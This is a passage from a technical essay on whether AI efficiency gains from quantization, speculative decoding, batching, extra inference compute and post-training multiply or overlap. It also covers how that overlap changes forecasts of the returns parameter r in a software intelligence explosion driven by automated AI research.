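which is 2.5x faster. A second fourfold cut to the same traffic reduces the time to 5 + 20 = 25, for a total speedup of 4x. Multiplying 2.5x by itself predicts 6.25x, so the interaction ratio is 0.64. No amount of further saving on memory traffic could make the system more than 5x faster.

If the second improvement instead makes the other 20% of the work four times faster, the total time is also 25. This improvement alone gives only a 1.18x speedup, so the predicted combined speedup is 2.9x and the interaction ratio is 1.36. The ratio is above 1 because reducing one bottleneck made the other improvement more valuable.

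Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, measured a collision between 4-bit weights and EAGLE-2, a form of speculative decoding. EAGLE-2 drafts a tree of possible continuations, and the large model checks the whole tree at once. The time per token, relative to ordinary decoding, is

(1/τ) × (d × T_d/T_t + T_v/T_t)

τ is the average number of tokens gained per round, d is the number of drafting steps, and T_d is the time for each step. T_t is the time the large model takes to generate one token by itself, and T_v is the time it takes to check the draft.

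When the large model has 16-bit weights, checking many tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the chip spends most of its time reading the weights either way. For Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia A100 chip, checking 60 tokens took less than 1.2 times as long as generating one. With 4-bit weights, it took 1.8 times as long, because the chip finished reading the weights sooner and the extra arithmetic added noticeable time. Quantization barely changed the number of accepted tokens, so if we ignore drafting time, the interaction ratio is at most 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

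The combination was still faster than either method alone in almost every test. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights on an RTX 3090, a consumer chip, where adding EAGLE-2 brought no further speedup.

Longer drafts could also reduce the speedup. For Llama 3 70B with 4-bit weights, going from four drafting steps to six raised the average number of tokens gained per round from 3.57 to 3.81, but the speedup fell from 2.12x to 1.80x. Ordinary speculative decoding, in which an 8-billion-parameter model drafts a single sequence, was faster than both, at 2.31x.

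Zhang and colleagues then placed the 8-billion-parameter model between EAGLE-2 and the large model. The smaller model checks the tree and passes on one sequence, so the large model has fewer tokens to check. This raised the speedup to 2.78x, which shows that better design can recover some of the lost gain. The result doesn't show that the gains multiply, because all these speedups are relative to the 4-bit model. A 16-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes, too much for the single 80-gigabyte chip they used.

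### Batching uses the same spare arithmetic

Speculative decoding and batching both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so they can compete for it. On a hypothetical chip, reading 16-bit weights takes 10 milliseconds, reading 4-bit weights takes 2.5 milliseconds, and arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds per token. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two. Each 50-token draft takes no time to produce and yields four output tokens.

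| Setup | Time per pass | Tokens produced | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, one request | 10 ms | 1 | 1x |
| 4-bit weights | 2.5 ms | 1 | 4x |
| Speculative decoding | 10 ms | 4 | 4x |
| 4-bit weights and speculative decoding | 5 ms | 4 | 8x |
| Batch of 100 requests | 10 ms | 100 | 100x |
| Batch of 100 with 4-bit weights | 10 ms | 100 | 100x |
| Batch of 100 with speculative decoding | 500 ms | 400 | 8x |

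With one request, 4-bit weights and speculative decoding together give an 8x speedup, half the 16x expected from multiplying their separate gains. With a batch of 100 requests, arithmetic already takes as long as reading from memory, so 4-bit weights add no speed. Speculative decoding makes the batch much slower, because the chip has to check 5,000 drafted tokens to produce 400. An engineer would use a shorter draft or none.

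The example leaves out memory limits, which can make quantization and batching complements. Storing a 70-billion-parameter model in 4 bits takes about 35 gigabytes, which leaves 45 on an 80-gigabyte chip for users' caches. Room for more caches allows a larger batch. Quantizing the caches should also help more in large batches of long texts, because the chip can use one read of the weights for the whole batch but must read a separate cache for each request.

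Quantizing activations also works well with batching, since it makes arithmetic faster. *QSpec* (2024) applies it to speculative decoding. The draft and the check share 4-bit weights, but the draft uses 4-bit activations for speed and the check uses 16-bit ones for accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, this speeds up batches but not single requests.

### Which savings can be multiplied

The evidence supports different rules for different pairs of methods:

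| Pair | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Low-precision weights and activations | Capacities nearly multiply, except at about 2 bits |
| Pruning, then quantization | Damage usually close to additive, sometimes worse |
| Very long training and later quantization | Can interfere, depending on the learning rate |
| 4-bit weights and speculative decoding | Speedups overlap |
| Large batches and speculative decoding | Speedups overlap, and the combination can be slower |
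| 4-bit weights and batching | Speedups overlap, but the freed memory allows larger batches |
| Quantized caches and batching | Likely complements on long texts |

The batching entries are based on calculations about how chips work rather than controlled comparisons, and the bottleneck can change with the chip, the batch size or the length of the text. To estimate a total speedup, a forecaster should therefore estimate memory traffic and arithmetic separately for the intended use, then add or overlap the resulting times. Multiplying published speedups skips this step, and most of those speedups were measured on systems where the same bottleneck had not yet been reduced.

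## Spending compute on longer reasoning instead of more training

Quantization and faster decoding reduce the computing resources needed for each token. Developers can also change how much computation goes into an answer by letting the model reason at greater length, sampling many answers and picking one, or searching through a tree of partial answers. With enough extra computation, a model can often match another that had more training.

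### The exchange curve

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and compute per answer on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the combinations that give the same performance form a roughly L-shaped curve. At the top left is a lightly trained model that uses a lot of compute on each answer, and at the bottom right is a heavily trained model that uses little. Between them the curve slopes down, and a developer can use more of one kind of compute to reduce the other. Beyond the slope, adding more of one kind no longer reduces the amount needed of the other.

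The exchange rate is the amount of inference compute that replaces a tenfold increase in training compute. The span is the range over which the exchange works.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides. Jones trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method, in which a network learns by playing itself and chooses moves with a tree search. The search covered 64 nodes (positions in the tree) during training, and Jones varied it from 1 to 512 afterwards. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one node.

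The rate surprised Jones because choosing a move takes so much less compute than training a network. The likely explanation, according to Jones, is that search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for answering users. At Jones's rate, ten times more training would cut the 100 units to 6.7 and the total from 101 to 16.7. If answering users took only 1 unit, the same change would raise the total from 2 to about 10. At this rate, total compute is lowest when training uses about 1.2 times as much compute as answering users.

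### Rates for different methods

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the exchange for several methods by fitting curves to published results and extending Jones's experiments. They counted only the part of each curve where one order of magnitude of either kind of compute replaces at least a sixth of an order of magnitude of the other:

| Method | Largest span in training compute | Largest span in inference compute |
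|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 orders of magnitude | 0.7 |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |

Their rule of thumb is that each method cuts either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. The estimate for tasks whose answers are easy to check is much less certain than the rest, because it extends a fitted curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping.

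The exchange rate between training and search compute can also change with performance. In Hex, weak players needed slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Near perfect play, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute replaced only 1.1 orders of magnitude of search compute, and at perfect play the tradeoff disappeared.

Villalobos and Atkinson also checked whether two methods combine. In Hex, they varied the model's size and training length together with the search. The combined span, in orders of magnitude, was close to the sum of the separate spans, so the savings nearly multiplied. They doubt this is typical. Pruning a small model that has already had extra training would probably save less, since both methods reduce the number of parameters. Tree search and repeated sampling probably overlap too, because both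 query the model many times. The researchers did not test either pair.

A newer estimate covers reasoning models, which developers train, mainly through reinforcement learning, to think at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by training compute and compares the tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold reduction, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the post reports 1.4.

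The factor of 14 compares tokens rather than compute, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups followed Chinchilla's rule, the models with less training would have about a third as many parameters and would use only about 4.5 times as much compute per answer. The groups may also differ in release date and training methods, so the factor of 14 does not isolate the tradeoff between longer reasoning and more training.

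The trade-off between training and longer reasoning also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per extra token.

### A 14 times larger model

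Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two uses of compute on competition mathematics. They let a version of Google's PaLM 2 either revise its answers or search for a good solution using a second model that scored each step. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave one answer without search or revision.

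To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute for training and inference. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

D_pretrain is the number of training tokens and D_inference is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime, before any extra sampling. The 3 appears because training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference. For M = 14, the three workloads they tested give very different allowances:

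| Lifetime output per training token | Inference compute allowed to the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 tokens | 258x |
| 0.79 tokens | 63x |
| 22 tokens | 16x |

On easy and intermediate questions, the smaller model with extra inference compute usually did better than the larger model, especially when it had little text to generate over its lifetime. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the smaller model solved a question in 2,048 attempts.

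The researchers chose the best way to spend compute for each level of question difficulty. This matched the results of ordinary sampling that used up to four times as much compute, but they didn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty. They also enlarged the comparison model without adding training data, and a large model trained on more data might have been harder to beat.

The experiment measures substitution but not the interaction ratio, because Snell and colleagues did not give the larger model the extra inference compute.

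### Choosing training and sampling together

If a developer knows that a model will make many attempts at each problem, the best way to train it changes. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures how unlikely the model is to produce at least one correct answer in k attempts. Training takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token in each of k attempts takes about 2Nk. Halving the parameters therefore doubles the number of attempts that fit in a fixed inference budget. Because the joint law includes this advantage of small models, which Chinchilla's rule leaves out, its optimal model is smaller and trained on more data.

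To test this, the researchers used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they had trained for unusually long. They compared the best of these with the best model that followed Chinchilla's rule, giving both the same training and inference budgets. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the results were:

| | Trained for longer | Chinchilla's rule |
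|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
| Attempts | about 27 | about 2 |
| Passages with at least one correct attempt | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The middle two rows follow from the budgets. The model trained for longer also did better on the other seven tasks, although on three of them both models scored below 2%. Under a second version of the law, which predicts accuracy directly, the optimal training was even longer.

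These scores are a form of pass@k, so a user who can't check the answers would get much less from 27 attempts. The tests also cover only models with fewer than a billion parameters, while the recommendations extend to training runs of 10^25 operations.

Very long training has other drawbacks. Roberts and colleagues found that the recommended training was somewhat shorter when they tuned the models on specific tasks, which fits Springer and colleagues' finding that heavily trained models are harder to tune. Quantization can also harm a model more after long training, and the joint law doesn't account for this. A developer who plans to train for longer, sample more and quantize the model would need to test all three together.

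The best training method can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues tuned models either on the correct moves alone or on written reasoning followed by the moves. Training on moves alone raised scores on a single attempt at every model size, but training on written reasoning let larger models find a wider range of correct solutions over several attempts.

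*Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) also links inference to model size. It derives a formula in which running several parallel streams through a model and combining their predictions is equivalent to adding parameters. The benefit depends on how much the streams differ.

### Substitutes can still multiply

Training and inference compute can replace each other, and their gains can still multiply. At Jones's rate, searching 15 times as much is worth ten times as much training. If a developer also adopts a training method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10x, the two changes together are worth 100 times as much training. The interaction ratio is 1 as long as the exchange rate stays constant. Where the trade-off curve bends, the extra search is worth less and the ratio changes.

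A forecaster can still count the training gain twice, by crediting the method with both a 10x gain in effective training compute and a 15x cut in the compute needed to run the model. The developer can use that one improvement either to build a stronger model that takes the same compute to run, or to get the same performance with 15 times less search.

Training gains can also multiply with cheaper tokens. If training halves the number of tokens a task needs and the price of each token also halves, the task costs a quarter as much.

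A training gain and a more economical reasoning method are more likely to overlap, because both can reduce the number of tokens. Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens on a problem, 4,000 of them on needless rechecking. Better training cuts the total to 5,000, including 1,000 of rechecking. A method that stops all needless rechecking then has less to remove:

| Setup | Tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|
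| Original model | 10,000 | 1x |
| Better training | 5,000 | 2x |
| No needless rechecking | 6,000 | 1.67x |
| Both | 4,000 | 2.5x |

Multiplying the separate savings predicts 3.3x, so the interaction ratio is 0.75. If quantization also halves the cost of each token, the total saving is 5x rather than the 6.7x expected from multiplying all three.

Better models don't always use fewer tokens, though. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters simple problems of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers. Larger models could solve longer problems, but when they were right, they used about as many tokens as smaller models did on problems of the same length. All five models belong to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which DeepSeek trained on the outputs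 of one larger model, so they may have copied its style of reasoning. The result is compatible with Ruiloba Portilla's, because a stronger model can reach a given benchmark score with fewer tokens by solving problems that a weaker one gets wrong.

Prices roughly show the combined effect. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks falls by a median of 73x a year, and cites an estimate of 82x for the price per token. If the two are comparable, token use barely changed and cheaper tokens accounted for nearly all the saving. But leaving out one group of results and averaging the rest gives a yearly fall of only 27x. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that because such costs are falling, the expense of long reasoning may not last, even though developers pay it for every answer.

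### A stronger model and more attempts

*Blind Spots* (2026) reports all four results needed to compare a better model with more attempts. It tested Tmax-9B, a small model, and the stronger GLM-5.2 on a set of command-line tasks, and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the task's own check:

| Model | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% |

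With 32 attempts, the smaller model, Tmax-9B, did better than GLM-5.2 did with one. The extra attempts raised Tmax-9B's score by 28.9 points and GLM-5.2's by 19.2, which looks like overlap. But GLM-5.2 could not have gained 28.9 points, because that would have put its score at 101.7%. Measured by failures, the extra attempts helped GLM-5.2 more, dividing its failures by 3.4 and Tmax-9B's by 2.8. As with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, choosing between these descriptions would take a curve of score against training compute.

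### Where the exchange stops

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts per problem increased 10,000-fold. On a set of real software bugs, one model solved 15.9% with a single attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt score at the time was 43%. These gains are useful when a program can check the answers.

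Without a reliable checker, the usual method is to sample several attempts and submit the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer, but more attempts make it more likely that the most common answer is the wrong one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that this limit applies to most practical uses, because few tasks have a sound checker.

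Imperfect checkers set a limit too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep trying until an answer passes a set of tests. If some wrong answers pass, more attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of passing answers that are right. An invented example shows the effect for two models:

| Model | Attempts that are right | Wrong attempts that pass | Passing answers that are right |
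|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 71% |
| Strong | 80% | 30% | 93% |

The weak model can't exceed 71% on this task, however many attempts it makes, while the strong one gets 80% with a single unchecked attempt. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that resampling a weak model can't match a strong enough one on tasks like these. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

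The example has the strong model's mistakes pass more often because *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found this pattern with fixed checks. A checker's error rate measured on an old model may therefore understate its error rate on a new one. The same paper warns that adding AI judges that share blind spots can make things worse.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by the selection method from failures caused by the tests it relies on. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 500 programs per task, and a selection method chose among them using tests the model had also written. The method picked a correct program on 26.3% of the tasks in one benchmark, while the best possible use of the same test results would have given 34.0%. On another benchmark, right and wrong programs often behaved identically in the tests, so a better selection method could not have told them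 apart.

Selecting among a model's attempts can't help if every attempt is wrong. Most of the remaining failures in the main software experiment of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) were of this kind. In such cases, a developer needs to improve the model or change how it searches. Snell and colleagues also found that more pretraining was the better use of compute in these cases.

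It is hard to show that a model can never solve a problem, though. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row. With 128 new attempts, the model solved about 19.5% of them. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average would fail 128 times in a row about 77% of the time, so some problems that seem impossible just take many attempts.

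More training also can't replace all reasoning. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of how information flows through a language model. They proved that for three tasks, including deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. In experiments, the number of tokens that leading reasoning models used grew roughly in proportion to input length, and the models failed when given smaller budgets. A model could avoid the long reasoning on such a task by running a short program, but if it has to work out the answer in text, more training can't remove the need for those tokens.

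## How overlap changes estimates of the software feedback loop

Overlap between software gains matters most to forecasters if AI systems take over AI research. A developer could then use each improvement to run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips and so find the next improvement sooner. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Forecasters express this as a single number, r. Some of them raise their estimates of r by multiplying gains from pretraining, post-training and inference, so their estimates could be too high if those gains overlap.

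### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the loop with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two such systems. The next steps depend on how many papers each further doubling takes:

| Papers needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
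|---|---|---|---|
| Triple each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
| Double each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 8 papers, 2 months |
| Rise by half each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the first row progress slows, and in the second it stays steady. In the third, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but nobody knows how far off they are.

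The general rule is that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. To double efficiency, researchers must therefore increase their cumulative effort by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many automated researchers are available to do that work, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

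This factor is 1 when r is 1. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and if r is 0.7, it takes 35% longer. The three rows of the table correspond to r values of 0.63, 1 and 1.7.

Software can still improve a lot when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times more efficient in 300 days.

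### Estimating r from two growth rates

Researchers can estimate r from human research, before any loop exists. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

r = log growth of efficiency / log growth of research effort

For example, if research effort doubles every year and efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson give an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition (90% range 0.8 to 2.4), based on comparing training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field. They also report central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but consider these less relevant to leading AI systems. For language models, they had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch AI, which suggested a value at least as high as for image recognition.

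The number of researchers is a rough measure of effort because it leaves out changes in their ability and the growing amount of compute they use for experiments. If effort grew faster than headcount, these estimates of r are too high.

### From training efficiency to all software

Most of these estimates cover training efficiency alone. Eth and Davidson argue that better training algorithms "interact multiplicatively" with post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning and scaffolds. They say the same of methods that make a model generate text faster, such as quantization. They think these other sources could raise r by up to 2x, and that new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could raise it by another 2x. Their best guess for r with all of these included is about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware is fixed, because researchers would no longer have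 growing compute for their experiments.

Assuming that gains multiply is reasonable for some pairs of improvements. In the chess experiments, for instance, stronger base models gained more from reinforcement learning. But reasoning training made step-by-step prompts largely redundant, and 4-bit weights reduced the gain from speculative decoding.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives a more detailed calculation. It starts from the same 1.4 and makes five adjustments:

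| Adjustment | Factor or change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms that work only at new scales | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

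The first adjustment converts capability into an equivalent number of researchers. Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. It then estimates how many of these doublings come from training a model with twice the effective compute. Forethought uses 2; small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

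The final estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought spreads its probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

The post-training adjustment is large enough to move the median across the threshold. Without it, the median is about 0.83, keeping the other factors and treating the last one as a 30% cut. Forethought chose the adjustment factor of 1.45 by judgement, and warned that post-training might have strongly diminishing returns if the base model does not improve. The factor may therefore already allow for some overlap.

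A Forethought appendix avoids having to convert capabilities by considering only the compute needed to run the same AI. It again starts with r at 1.4, then lowers it to about 1 because a gain in training efficiency does not always reduce the compute needed to run a model by the same factor. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a quarter of the compute has half the parameters, so a 4x gain in training efficiency may only halve the compute needed to run the model. Forethought then raises r to between 1 and 2 to account for distillation, pruning, quantization, better caching and sending easy tasks to smaller models.

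Overlap is a particular concern in this last step. Distillation and pruning both produce a smaller model, and sending easy tasks to a small model leaves fewer tasks on which a cheaper large model saves money. Some of these gains also have low limits. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers saves up to 4x, but developers can't keep repeating that cut, and r depends on continued growth.

### Adding up the components

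Suppose software efficiency S is the product of a pretraining component and a post-training component, and each grows as a power of the research effort spent on it, with exponents r1 and r2. If both kinds of effort grow in proportion to total effort E, then

S ∝ E^r1 × E^r2 = E^(r1 + r2)

The total r is therefore the sum of the two exponents, but only if effort on both components grows at the same rate. If both exponents are 0.6 and a developer has spent equal effort on each component, doubling both efforts multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or 2.3. Spending all the new effort on post-training instead triples the effort there, which multiplies efficiency by only 3^0.6, or 1.9.

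Overlap can be represented by an exponent d below 1 on the second component:

r = r1 + d × r2

With more components, each later term has its own discount. These discounts apply only if the overlap gets worse as gains accumulate. A constant interaction ratio would not change r, because it would reduce efficiency by the same factor at every date and leave the growth rate unchanged.

Suppose pretraining and post-training each improve efficiency by 3x a year. If the gains multiply, the total is 9x. Lifland and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.6 for post-training techniques by judgement, which would make the total 3 × 3^0.6, or 5.8x. The logarithm of the yearly gain is then 20% lower. If research effort is unchanged, r also falls by 20%, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.96.

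The two gains of 3x resemble published figures, though they were not measured as parts of one system. Epoch AI lists Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year for pretraining, and an informal estimate from Anthropic of 3x a year for post-training, which was published without reasoning. A forecaster could easily multiply the two. Patel and Han's joint rate for data and model recipes would imply an even larger cut of 28%, but their result is too noisy to use as a correction.

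If r falls from 1.2 to 0.96, it crosses the threshold, but the short-term effect may be small. By the simple rule, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if r is 1.2 and 3% more if r is 0.96. Forethought's model also accounts for limited compute and for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes progress only about 1.23x as fast. With these adjustments, each doubling takes 3.4% less time if r is 1.2 and 0.9% more if r is 0.96. After ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000x, progress would be 41% faster than at the start if r is 1.2 and 8% slower if r is 0.96.

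Even these figures overstate the difference over longer periods, because Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. An r that starts at 1.2 would fall to 1 a sixth of the way to those limits on a logarithmic scale. Forethought puts the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, so acceleration would end after a gain of between 10x and about 460x. Overlap would make it end earlier.

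Because estimates of r are so uncertain, overlap's effect on probabilities is more informative than its effect on the median. Cutting Forethought's whole range by 20% lowers the chance that r exceeds 1 from 58% to 48%, which is a meaningful but not decisive change.

The 20% cut also depends on the two components being equal in size. In Forethought's calculation, post-training adds only 45% to the rest. Applying the exponent of 0.6 to that addition reduces the final estimate from 1.2 to about 1.05. If the other factors in the calculation are right, the estimate stays above 1 for any exponent above 0.47.

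### Rates measured on whole systems

A good objection to this discount is that a rate measured on complete systems already includes the overlap, as the 22,000x total of Ho and colleagues does, so reducing it again would count the overlap twice. Overlap is also one reason improvements get harder to find, and historical estimates of r already reflect that difficulty.

The reply holds for the starting value of 1.4, because Epoch AI measured the overall efficiency of image-recognition training. It does not hold for Eth and Davidson's increase of up to 2x for post-training and faster generation, which they add to an estimate for training algorithms. It also does not hold for Forethought's factor of 1.45, though that factor may already be partly discounted.

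A rate measured in the past also reflects overlap only among the improvements that researchers combined at the time. Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers short of compute could turn to fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts, which take less compute to test. Those methods often address the same weaknesses, so overlap could become more serious during the loop than before.

A single rate for all software progress in training, including post-training, would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guessed 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x. If research effort triples each year, 10x gives an r of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the range gives 0.6 to 3.6. Ho expects that replacing the usual 3x with 10x would raise estimates of r several-fold, but it would only about double them if the growth of research effort stayed the same. He also notes that progress may have been slower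 before the recent expansion of post-training.

He intends his 10x as a rate for the whole system, so in principle it needs no discount for overlap. But it is a guess, informed by studies that mostly measure pretraining because developers publish little about their post-training compute. Those studies' central estimates range from 3x to 20x a year.

One common way to estimate efficiency gains is to find newer models that match an older one with less training compute. With few models to compare, this can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

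The other main method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, and Parker Whitfill of METR has raised a serious objection to it. One of Ho's papers treated software quality as depending only on the date, as if every developer had equally good software at any given time. In reality, some have better data and algorithms. If the leading developers both use more compute and have better software, the model may attribute software gains to compute, or fail to separate differences between developers from progress over time. According to Ho, Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If that means growth in the logarithm of efficiency, 3x a year would become 1.13x, and an r based on it would also fall ninefold. This possible error is much larger than the 20% discount for overlap.

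### A component that holds back the rest

Improvements that complement each other can still limit the feedback loop. If progress requires improving two components, automated researchers who can improve only one will soon run out of useful gains.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, describes a system with two processes whose compute costs add:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

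A is the overall efficiency, and A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. As with memory traffic during inference, improving one process alone has a limited effect. If each process initially uses half the resources, making the second 10 times more efficient gives an overall gain of only 1.8x, and no further improvement to that process can raise the gain above 2x. Making both 10 times more efficient gives 10x, about three times the result of multiplying the two separate 1.8x gains.

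In such a system, r is the average of the component values, weighted by each process's current share of the cost, rather than their sum. If the values are 2 and 0.5 and the costs start equal, r is 1.25. As the faster process gets cheaper, it accounts for less of the total cost, and r falls towards 0.5. Progress would accelerate and then slow down, which Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt.

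They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster, and less in developing new architectures. A low limit on further gains can also end a period of rapid progress. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the code's speed, however many automated researchers work on it.

Compute for experiments can hold back progress in the same way. In Forethought's model, research input is the product of cognitive labour and experimental compute, each raised to a power:

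research input = labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

Forethought's median assumption is that α is 0.5. Under that assumption, if labour and compute had been growing at the same rate and compute then stopped growing, r would fall by half. Forethought instead reduces r by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs, so developers could not run many more of them even as compute grew. Halving r at this step and keeping the later factors would bring the final estimate to about 0.8.

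The reduction could be even larger. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, labour's exponent equals its share of research spending. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If both inputs grew equally fast in the past, fixing compute would reduce r by about two-thirds. The exponent could be higher if experiments need less compute as software improves, since a fixed number of chips could then run more experiments. The strength of the compute bottleneck probably matters more to r than the exponent of 0.6, and it is just as poorly measured.

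### Progress with compute held fixed

The forecasts of r concern a loop with fixed hardware, but most past progress happened while training compute was growing. Part of that progress came from older innovations, such as the transformer, becoming more valuable at larger scales. Researchers with fixed hardware would not get those gains.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms estimate how much scale affects efficiency gains, using figures from the Gundlach paper. With the actual growth in compute, pretraining efficiency improved by 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have improved by only 155x, doubling about every 13 months.

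These totals appear to come from the first version of the Gundlach paper. The revision roughly halved the total gain up to 2023. Halving the total to 2025 too would give about 10,000x, or a doubling every 7.2 months. For fixed compute, the revised gain over an LSTM is 7.9x at small scale and grows by about 2.4x with each tenfold increase in compute. If the 7.9x applies at around 10^15 operations, the gain is roughly 100x at 10^18, or up to 200x with mixture of experts. That would be a doubling every 13 to 14 months. Forethought's conclusion that fixing compute halves the rate therefore still holds after the revision, although the extrapolation behind the larger total remains very uncertain.

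The fixed-compute rate also depends almost entirely on the switch to the transformer. Without it, the gain in the revised small-scale results is about 3x in eight years, or a doubling roughly every five years. These figures exclude gains from better data and post-training, so they don't measure all software progress.

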